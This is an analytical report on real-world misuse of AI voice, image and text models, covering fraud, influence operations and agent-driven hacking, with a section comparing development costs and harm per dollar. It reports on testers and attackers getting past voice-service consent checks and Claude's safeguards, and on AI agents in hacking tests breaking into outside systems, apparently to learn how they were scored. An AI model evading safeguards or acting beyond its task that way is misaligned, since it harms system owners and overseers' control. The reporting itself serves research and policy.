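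In 2019 a manager at a British energy company wired about $243,000 after a call in what he took to be his boss's voice. The caller, imitating the German chief executive, pressed him to pay a supplier quickly, and the money went through an account in Hungary to Mexico. The Washington Post wrote in its headline at the time that voice-mimicking software was "reportedly used", and that caution still seems right.

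In 2020 fraudsters used a cloned voice and forged emails to get a bank manager in Hong Kong to authorise $35 million in transfers. Because they used both, the case doesn't show how well the voice would have worked alone. Hassan says the clone impersonated a client of the bank, while Erukude and colleagues say it impersonated a director, describe the bank as Emirati, and count 17 transfers. Both may be right about the voice, since the client could have been a company director.

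The $25 million Hong Kong case of 2024 relied on video as well as sound. An employee of a multinational company joined what looked like a Zoom meeting with the chief financial officer and several colleagues, but the people on the screen were deepfakes. Seeing several familiar faces at once probably did the most to reassure the victim, so describing the case only as voice cloning would be incomplete.

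Erukude and colleagues also list a 2025 fraud in which fake YouTube live streams showed Elon Musk promising to double viewers' cryptocurrency. Investors lost up to $20 million. This fraud too combined video with voice, but unlike in the company cases, the fraudsters needed no information about any particular victim and could show everyone the same clip.

The two earliest cases happened before voice cloning reached ordinary consumers in 2023. If those cases did involve cloning, determined criminals had usable tools years before the current services existed. Neither Hassan nor Erukude and colleagues name the software used in any of these cases, so their accounts don't show what the models cost to develop or whether they were open or hosted.

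A single large fraud can also change an annual total substantially. The Hong Kong video call cost nearly as much as all 135 AI-related business email cases the FBI recorded in 2025, so one more case of that size would have nearly doubled the year's figure. Because the FBI depends on people filing complaints with a US agency, its data may omit frauds against companies in Hong Kong or Britain.

### Politicians, officials and a school principal

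Not all impersonators are after money. In January 2024, shortly before the New Hampshire presidential primary, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. This is among the best-documented cases of voice cloning because the political consultant behind it admitted his role. After the call, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone networks, fined him $6 million and banned robocalls with AI-generated voices, according to NBC Miami. He also faced criminal charges. The call's effect on turnout is much harder to establish.

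In 2025 someone impersonated Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* cites the incident as a danger to national security, in support of a petition for action against voice-cloning companies. The FBI warned the public in May 2025 about messages from people posing as senior US officials, and warned in December that the campaign was continuing.

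Private individuals can be targets too. Sharma and colleagues mention a high-school athletic director who cloned his principal's voice to fabricate racist remarks. Fraud statistics would not include this case, because neither the principal nor the people who believed the recording paid anyone.

### Whether voice services check for consent

Voice-cloning companies can try to confirm that the speaker has consented. The weakest check is a box that the user ticks to claim consent. A stronger check requires the speaker to read a specific sentence aloud during sign-up, then compares that recording with the voice in the uploaded sample. A scammer who has only a clip from social media should fail this check, because the clip won't contain that sentence.

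In 2024 the investigative outlet Proof News examined eight popular voice-cloning services and found that most made little or no attempt to establish consent, according to letters from the Joint Economic Committee. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

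According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past it by playing an existing recording from a computer. This is why NBC counts five services with easily bypassed safeguards and Consumer Reports counts four. Only Descript did noticeably better, requiring a specific spoken statement of consent that is hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service. A custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four.

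Speechify had added a safeguard by the time of a second test in 2026, but it did not work. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles ran the test for the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups. According to the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), Speechify now shows users a script to read aloud but never checks whether they have read it. Users can also skip this step by uploading a file. They then tick the same kind of box as before. Opening an account requires only an email address.

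The students then tried scripts based on known scams, including one from a boss asking for gift cards and one from a grandchild in jail who needed $5,000 for bail. The service voiced all of them. On Speechify's more advanced product, the students cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the message of the New Hampshire robocall, more than two years after the original led to a fine and criminal charges.

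The Consumer Federation of America announced in July 2026 that it had filed the complaint with the FTC and state attorneys general. It alleges that Speechify's practices are unfair, deceptive and abusive (Consumer Federation of America, 2026), but no regulator has made that finding. The test is more useful than the legal argument because other people can repeat it. It shows what the service allowed, but doesn't show that any fraudster used Speechify.

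All these tests covered hosted services. Someone who runs a downloaded voice model doesn't even have to tick a box. Criminals may therefore prefer either hosted services or downloaded models, depending on which is more convenient, and there is no public count of how many use each.

Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs and Lovo to ask for some of the missing numbers. She asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for fraud, how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had detected only after the voice had been cloned. She also asked how often the company succeeds in blocking "no-go voices", its term for the voices of certain public figures, which users may not clone.

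*Alania-2*, a November 2026 paper on a Turkish voice-cloning system, describes two levels of protection. Customers who want a "professional" clone must supply a live reading, which the system compares with the speaker's voice. The developers acknowledge that the only safeguard against misuse of instant clones is the user's own statement of consent. They do not yet watermark the audio, and they have no rule on the voices of public figures beyond the general requirement of consent.

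## What is documented about misuse of text models

Most of the evidence on misuse of text models comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish accounts of users they have banned. These companies can read users' prompts, so they know in unusual detail what each user asked for, but they know much less about what happened next. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents its cases as the most notable the company found, not as typical. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't follow an influence operation once the material has been distributed. Reports like this can't show how common misuse is, and their estimates of harm often rest on what the perpetrators typed into a chatbot.

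### Phishing and scams

A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to get the reader to click a link or hand over a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of how well language models write such emails, in which 101 volunteers were split into four groups and sent phishing emails. Generic emails got 12 percent of recipients to click. Emails that human experts tailored to each recipient got 54 percent, and so did emails from an automated system that looked each person up online and wrote the message. When a human corrected the system's work, the rate was 56 percent.

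With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54 and 56 percent is less than one person. The gap between tailored and generic emails is more reliable, but it mostly measures the value of tailoring, since the human experts did just as well as the models. The model saves the expert's time, so a criminal can tailor emails to people who were not worth the effort before. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* gives the same 54 and 12 percent, which appear to come from this study. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen got 11 percent of 108 older volunteers to click on emails written by commercial chatbots. That test had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the chatbots contributed.

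Outside the laboratory, the best-described users are scam centres, compounds where workers defraud people online in shifts. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) traced networks to Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an operation, probably based in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran investment, romance and gambling scams at the same time and also posed as the police. Its workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets, invent personas and make pictures of forged passports and legal notices. The scammers' own messages suggest hundreds of targets and some losses of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses and does not know the total. Other chats recorded workers' debts and fines and mentioned escape attempts, so some of the people using ChatGPT may have been victims of trafficking.

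OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which used social media ads for a fake dating service to attract Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". OpenAI thinks this network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, again judging mainly by the scammers' own messages. The report's individual sums also need checking, since it converts one demand for 20.5 million rupiah into $12,000, when it was closer to $1,200 at 2026 exchange rates.

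A third group posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims, so its targets had already lost money once. It used ChatGPT mostly for translation. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms provide outside confirmation of this scam.

Scam centres wrote scripts and hired translators long before ChatGPT, and OpenAI judges that a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches people, whatever it uses AI for. In a case from April 2026, a model replaced most of the staff. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps on which Claude operated about three in four profiles. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and users paid to keep matching and chatting. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day, enough to occupy hundreds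 of human workers.

Real people took the video calls on those apps, and models from other companies made the profile pictures and suggested replies. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost.

Outside sources confirm that scammers use text models but add little about the amount of harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the reports added from May to July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They include Google's allegation that a group used its Gemini model to build phishing sites for text-message scams, and a supposedly AI-powered chat platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. Neither that figure nor the FBI's figure for AI-related investment fraud measures how much AI contributed.

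### Influence operations

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned Russian and Iranian accounts involved in such operations. The Russian operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and, in some countries, to influence domestic politics. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they ran a fake research centre whose local employees wrote much of its output and apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false stories spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.

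The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), one of these reports led OpenAI to the widest-reaching influence operation it has found. The operators had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

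OpenAI counts the politician's response as evidence of reach. But the decisive step was impersonating an education authority, which people could do before chatbots existed. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports of success need independent confirmation.

The Iranian operators relied more on the model's writing. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though the number who read the articles is unknown. The operators' social media comments drew few likes, views or replies.

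Experts disagree about how much the model helped. OpenAI thought both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that the model made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who studies online influence, agrees about the Russians but told NPR that ChatGPT did more than make the Iranians' work easier. He thinks it gave them English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years ago.

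OpenAI and Anthropic both rate reach on the Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories, up to Six, mean wider exposure. The table lists five of Anthropic's cases and one from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Operation | What the model did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts, briefings and staff contracts | Four |
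| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Drafted testimony for the United Nations and files on critics | Three |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones with a political slant | Two |
| Iranian opposition group in exile | Impersonated an activist in live chats | Two |
| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | One |
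| Chinese posts on US tariffs and technology | Wrote short comments and drew cartoons | One |

The amount of text had little to do with how far an operation reached. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic examined got little visible response. The Central African operation had the widest reach because it had a radio station, which Russia's Wagner mercenary group had funded. OpenAI similarly found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because of the accounts that posted them. Ben Nimmo, then OpenAI's lead investigator of such campaigns, had already argued in 2024 that AI adds volume and improves translation but does not solve the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Both companies try to ban operators before they build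 an audience, so the cases they describe may be less successful than the ones they miss.

Audience size is also the wrong measure when the target is one person. The Iranian exile group had Claude imitate a real activist's style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then pose as him to his contacts, who Anthropic believes didn't know. The group also built profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories, which could endanger them if the files leaked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian campaign whose accounts promoted a supposed expert community in Israel. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the community's material put real researchers' names on work that was not theirs.

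### Intrusion and extortion

The misuse of text models has gone furthest beyond writing text in computer crime. In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in health care, government, emergency services and religion, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and using other software. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes how Claude harvested passwords, broke into networks and chose which data to steal. It then analysed the stolen financial records to decide how much ransom to demand, and wrote the ransom notes displayed on victims' screens. Anthropic concluded that criminals were using models to carry out attacks as well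 as to get advice.

By 2026 this way of working had spread. Anthropic banned several people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The same attacker also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Other suspected members took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. Anthropic doesn't report how many victims paid.

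One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and breached at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist then combined the stolen records with older leaks, including health identifiers and data from justice systems, to build a dark web service where visitors could search by name for people linked to a political movement. As with fake nudes, the main victims are private individuals, although nobody has counted how many suffered harassment or worse.

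Anthropic argues that the model mainly adds speed and labour. People still choose the targets, review the results and decide how to make money from them, and the attacks use familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. The company also claims that no operation depended on an entirely new technique. That is true of the general methods, but the French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and a Chinese group found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would once have needed a skilled team is plausible, but it is an investigator's estimate, and no experiment comparable to the phishing study supports it.

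Outside sources support some of the record. In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of a hotel Wi-Fi attack used by a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report. Atherton lists a ransomware operator, nicknamed JADEPUFFER, that was reportedly driven by a language model, and a separate extortion case in which the attacker used AI to break into a company's cloud account. Atherton's roundup for February to April adds the theft of sensitive Mexican government data by an attacker who used Claude and had reportedly bypassed its safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) describes more modest misuse of ChatGPT, which hackers were mostly fitting into their existing tools.

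Not all of these attackers used the most expensive models, so harm done with text can't be assumed to involve a frontier language model. The malicious hackers in Anthropic's report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no such activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 *AI Threat Tracker* described malware that Russian military hackers used in Ukraine. The malware used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to write commands while it ran.

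### Weapons and violence

Most evidence about biological weapons concerns capability and intent, not harm. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus. Four people (5.2 percent) in the language model group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the other group, which is not a significant difference.

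The trial is therefore evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists. It can't rule out a smaller benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. The trial also didn't cover experts or newer models. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but it no longer says this about its current models.

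Anthropic also published five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. One researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The company's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it reports no victims. Under this report's definitions, the cases are hazards and may not be misuse.

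The conventional weapons cases are easier to classify, because the users were plainly building weapons. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude as software engineers, with one writing guidance code for a rocket, another doing research and a third checking the code. They test-fired a rocket, but the test seems to have failed, since they asked Claude why within hours. A team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of drones that could pick targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested parts of it on real hardware. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group put a working weapon into service, and it reports no attack with the Russian team's software.

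Documented injuries and deaths come from more ordinary violence. The AI Incident Database includes a 2025 school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, that injured three pupils and whose planning reportedly involved ChatGPT. It also includes a claim that the chatbot helped plan the fatal shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Both would be misuse with real victims, but an attacker's use of a chatbot doesn't show that the attack would have failed without it. A search engine might have supplied the same answers.

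### Why text misuse is undercounted

Text has no visible sign of its origin, and software is not much better than readers at recognising AI writing. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* quotes the technology chief of a detection company, who said in 2024 that reliable detectors did not exist and probably never would. Operators also deliberately make detection harder, and several in Anthropic's report told Claude to remove the typical marks of AI writing.

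A second reason is that language models often do work that people already did. A fake nude made by a nudify service probably would not exist otherwise, and it can be counted. But a victim whose scammer used ChatGPT to translate messages still files a romance scam complaint, as they would have if a human had translated them. Even a large rise in complaints caused by AI would be hard to tell apart from one with another cause.

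The evidence also depends on what companies disclose. A provider sees only its own service and decides which cases to publish. It has reasons to show that its safety team catches people and to withhold figures that would make its product look dangerous. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned against reading too much into OpenAI's first such report in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. The later reports are longer and more detailed, but they still don't give the share of users who misuse the service.

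People can also switch to models that nobody monitors. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later returned to have reports edited, and these suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, partly supported by Chinese models running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI learned of this only through the editing requests, and without them the campaign might not have been documented.

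Incident databases don't fill this gap, because they rely largely on published reports. Of the 109 entries added between February and April 2026, Atherton put 22 under scams and consumer fraud with synthetic media, 11 under synthetic sexual abuse and five under cybersecurity and malicious automation. Atherton warns that such groupings reflect what the editors researched and do not measure how often harm occurs. The counts also aren't weighted by severity. In the next roundup, a student who posted one fake nude of a classmate and a chat platform linked to $75 million in scam proceeds each count as one entry.

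The harm missing from this undercount may be small. Many of the influence operations that companies disclosed reached almost nobody, and some of the undisclosed ones probably failed too. But because the data are incomplete, the larger number of recorded image cases doesn't prove that text models have done less harm.

### Harms that are mostly not misuse

Some of the most serious allegations against frontier language models involve no malicious user. A lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleges that ChatGPT reinforced and romanticised a Colorado man's suicidal thoughts before he died. In another case from the AI Incident Database, Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced the delusions of a Florida user who later killed himself. The user is the victim in both cases, so the allegations, if true, describe a malfunction or a badly designed product. Atherton's two roundups list 20 entries in the groups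 that cover such cases, but those groups also include other chatbot problems, such as poor customer support.

Leaving these cases out makes frontier language models look less harmful, relative to image models, than they would in a comparison of all harms. A chatbot can harm the person using it over months of conversation, whereas an image generator rarely harms anyone until a person asks it for a harmful picture.

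The school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026 falls between the categories. OpenAI's systems had flagged violent chats beforehand, but the company allegedly did not alert the police. That complaint doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT helped the attacker.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents also broke into outside computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation group METR examined a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found that some 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, apparently mostly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed four cases of its own in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left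 the models connected to the internet. These intrusions had real victims, but no person had directed the agents to attack them, so the intrusions count as unintended actions by a model rather than misuse.

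## Development costs and harm per dollar

Whether cheap models did more harm for the money depends on what "the money" covers. A model has at least four costs:

- The final training run is the computing that produces the version the developer releases.
- Full development also includes the experiments, failed attempts, data and staff behind that run.
- An adaptation is the fine-tuning of an existing model.
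- The cost of one abusive output is the price of making a single fake picture, phone call or message.

The developer pays the first two costs, whoever adapts the model pays the third, and the abuser pays the fourth. Published figures mostly cover the final training run, because anyone who knows the number of chips, the hours and the hourly price can calculate its cost.

### Image and video models

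The usual figure for Stable Diffusion's training cost, about $600,000, comes from a Twitter post by Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, Mostaque said that training took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which he valued at market prices. The team used 256 chips, so the run would have lasted about 24 days. The Decoder adds that research staff and data probably cost more, but gives no figure for them.

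Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2025) have since trained an image model from scratch for $1,890, which they describe in *Stretching Each Dollar* as 118 times cheaper than Stable Diffusion models. But 118 times $1,890 is about $223,000, well short of Mostaque's $600,000, the best-known figure for a cheap model. The hourly price probably explains the difference. Mostaque's figures imply $4 per chip-hour, while *Stretching Each Dollar* assumes $1.50 for the same chip. At that rate, his 150,000 hours would cost $225,000, more than 60 percent less.

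The $1,890 pays for about 63 hours on eight newer H100 chips. It excludes the computing used to convert the captions and images into a form the model could train on. The team also used an existing text encoder and an existing image compressor, and about 40 percent of its 37 million training images came from Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. The figure is therefore the cost of one more image model when several others already exist. An earlier project, which *Stretching Each Dollar* also describes, had used common efficiency techniques to bring the cost of a model like Stable Diffusion 2 below $50,000.

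Past harm should be compared with the $600,000 for Stable Diffusion, not with these lower figures, because Stable Diffusion has often been the model involved when investigators could name one. The lower figures reflect how cheap a capable image model has become.

Video models are more expensive to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax spent between $5 million and $51 million on the final run of its video model Hailuo 02, with a median of $18 million. If Alibaba's Wan models, the main tools for sexual AI video, cost a similar amount, then the newest form of this abuse comes from models that cost millions of dollars rather than hundreds of thousands. Still-image models can be expensive too. Mostaque guessed that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 took a million A100-hours, which would cost $4 million at his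 hourly price.

### Voice models

Voice cloning offers the clearest examples of low development costs. *F5-TTS* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that copies a voice from a few seconds of audio, with publicly released code and weights. Training took "over one week" on eight A100 chips. One full week is 1,344 chip-hours, which would cost about $2,000 at $1.50 per chip-hour or $5,400 at $4. Because training took longer than a week, both figures are minimums for the final run. They also exclude the smaller test models and the rival system retrained for comparison.

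One person with enough time can build a voice-cloning model. *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (Betker, 2023) describes TorToise, an open model that Betker built as an independent researcher over a year, using eight consumer graphics cards. He trained it on 49,000 hours of audiobooks and podcasts collected from the internet. Eight cards running nonstop for a year would total about 70,000 hours of computing, some 50 times the minimum for F5-TTS, though on less powerful hardware. Betker gives no total cost in dollars, and an estimate based on the hardware would leave out his year of work.

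Developers now also train small voice models on much more data, so a model that is cheap to run may not be cheap to train. Clark and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a laptop on 6.1 million hours of speech, about 64 times as much as was used for F5-TTS.

Adapting a voice model costs less than training one. *BanglaBox* (2026) reports adapting an open voice-cloning model to Bangla in about 28 hours on a single H100 chip, which would cost $42 to $84 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The whole project, including comparison runs and tests, took about 180 chip-hours, or $270 to $540, about six times as much as the main run.

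A fraudster usually doesn't need to adapt a model, because the most popular approach in the research literature works from one short voice sample, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). For most impersonation fraud, the abuser therefore pays only to generate the output.

### What one fake costs

Generating a single image or voice clip costs almost nothing. In 2022, the web version of Stable Diffusion cost about $12 for roughly 1,000 prompts, or about 1.2 cents each. The downloadable version was free, ran on an ordinary graphics card and did not block sexual prompts. The voice model F5-TTS takes about nine seconds to generate a minute of speech, so the speech for a one-minute call would cost less than half a cent on a chip rented at $1.50 an hour.

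Text is cheap to generate too, and a scammer using ChatGPT's free tier may pay nothing for a short message. A fake photo, a fake voice and a fake email therefore cost almost the same to make, even though the training costs of the models behind them differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. This weakens the idea that low training costs led directly to more misuse. Low training costs have more effect on how many groups can build a model and whether a small team can afford to give one away.

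### Language models

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public estimates for language models. It estimates that the final training run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures cover electricity and the share of the hardware's value that each run used up. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, but the chips remained useful afterwards.

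Pricing the same chip-hours at public cloud rates gives cost estimates about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think this overstates the cost for companies that own their chips or negotiate private deals. They also warn that their estimates for individual models are accurate only to within a factor of three or four, so GPT-4's final run could have cost from about $10 million to $160 million.

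For GPT-4 and three other models, they also estimated the cost of full development. They assumed that total computing, including experiments and failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost. Applying these ranges to the $40 million puts GPT-4's full development cost at very roughly $70 million to $310 million.

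Costs have risen since then. Epoch AI, the research group where Cottier works, estimates that OpenAI trained a later model, GPT-4.5, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and the three high values give $1.19 billion. This range is too wide because it assumes that all three inputs are at the same extreme. If they vary independently, an 80 percent range is closer to $200 million to $750 million, with a middle value of about $390 million. Even $750 million is doubtful, since Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in that period cost about $500 million together.

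In a newer estimate, Epoch AI calculates that xAI, the company behind the largest image-abuse episode, used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of about $490 million. The estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, but it fits the longer trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training runs up to July 2026 and finds that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4.

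The cost of the final training run has also become a poor guide to what companies spend. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. According to Denain and Wu, final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of such spending at OpenAI, and for 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, both Chinese developers.

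Those shares imply a much larger gap between the cost of the final run and the cost of full development than the factor of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used. Cottier's team counted work on one model, while Denain and Wu included general research, the generation of training data and unreleased models. Some of that research benefits the next model, so there is no single correct way to decide how much of its cost belongs to GPT-4.5.

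Company totals are larger still, but they are less suitable as measures of development cost because they include the cost of answering customers' requests. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

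By any of these methods, Stable Diffusion and the open voice models cost a small fraction of what a frontier language model costs, which supports part of the claim about cost. The claim doesn't hold for every image model, and it is weakest for video and for image features inside frontier products.

### Dividing harm by cost

The simplest way to combine harm and cost is to divide one by the other:

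R = H / C

Harm per dollar is the documented harm from a model divided by its development cost. With development costs of $600,000 for Stable Diffusion and $40 million for GPT-4, the text model cost about 67 times as much as the image model. It would therefore have to cause about 67 times as much harm for the two to be equal per dollar. If it had caused 50 times as much, the image model would still have caused more harm per dollar.

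The table shows how this factor depends on which models are compared. It uses the final run in every case and the middle estimate where there is a range.

| Image, video or voice model | Final run | Factor against GPT-4 ($40 million) | Factor against Grok 4 ($490 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The low-budget image model of 2025 | $1,890 | 21,000 | 259,000 |
| F5-TTS (voice) | about $2,000 | 20,000 | 245,000 |
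| Image model like Stable Diffusion 2, trained efficiently | $50,000 | 800 | 9,800 |
| Stable Diffusion | $600,000 | 67 | 820 |
| DALL-E 2 | about $4 million | 10 | 120 |
| Hailuo 02 (video) | $18 million | 2 | 27 |

The factor ranges from 2 to 259,000 depending on which models are compared, and the table has no data on harm. Comparing a research project with Grok 4 makes image models look worse, while comparing Hailuo 02 with GPT-4 does the reverse.

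Even the figure of 67 mixes two accounting methods. The $600,000 for Stable Diffusion is a rental price, while the $40 million for GPT-4 covers wear on the hardware plus electricity. Using a rental price for GPT-4 as well would roughly double the factor to 133. Pricing Stable Diffusion's chips at $1.50 an hour instead of $4 would then raise it to about 356. If GPT-4 cost only a quarter of the estimate, the original factor would fall to 17.

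The incident counts barely affect the result. If harm is measured by the 86 image entries and 78 text entries from Marchal and colleagues, harm per dollar is 74 times higher for images than for text. If the counts were swapped, it would still be 60 times higher. The ratio mostly reflects Stable Diffusion's low development cost.

The calculation also divides the harm from a whole category of models by the cost of one model. The 86 image entries can include pictures from Midjourney, DALL-E and many other generators. A fair comparison would use the total cost of all misused image models and all misused language models, but nobody has published those totals.

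A more basic problem is that harm per dollar rises when training gets cheaper, even if the harm stays the same. If Stable Diffusion had cost $50,000 to train instead of $600,000 and had caused the same harm, its harm per dollar would have been 12 times higher. A developer could also lower its ratio by spending more on training than it needed to.

### Cases the ratio handles badly

Small open language models are an awkward case because they are cheap and produce text, and their harm per dollar depends on whether the original training is counted. Suppose a scammer spends $50 adapting one and uses it to steal $5,000. Counting only the scammer's spending, that is $100 of harm per dollar. To match that ratio, GPT-4 would have to be responsible for $4 billion in fraud, more than four times all the AI-related losses that the FBI recorded for 2025. If the original developer spent $1 million on the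 model and that money is counted too, the scammer's version causes only half a cent of harm per dollar.

A model with a very large lawful audience creates the opposite problem. A hypothetical language model that costs $400 million to develop and has a billion users, one in 100,000 of them an abuser, has 10,000 abusers, or one for every $40,000 of development cost. A $2,000 voice model with 100 users, all of them fraudsters, has one abuser for every $20. By this ratio, the voice model is 2,000 times worse, although the language model has 100 times as many abusers. The ratio also doesn't count the benefit to the language model's 999,990,000 lawful users.

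The largest episode on record, involving Grok, can count against either an expensive frontier product or a cheap image model, depending on whether Grok's image feature is treated as part of Grok 4. Dividing Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for Grok 4 by the New York Times estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images gives about $272 of training cost per image. Epoch AI doesn't give a separate cost for the image feature. If that feature had cost as little as Stable Diffusion, the figure would be 33 cents, lower by a factor of about 800.

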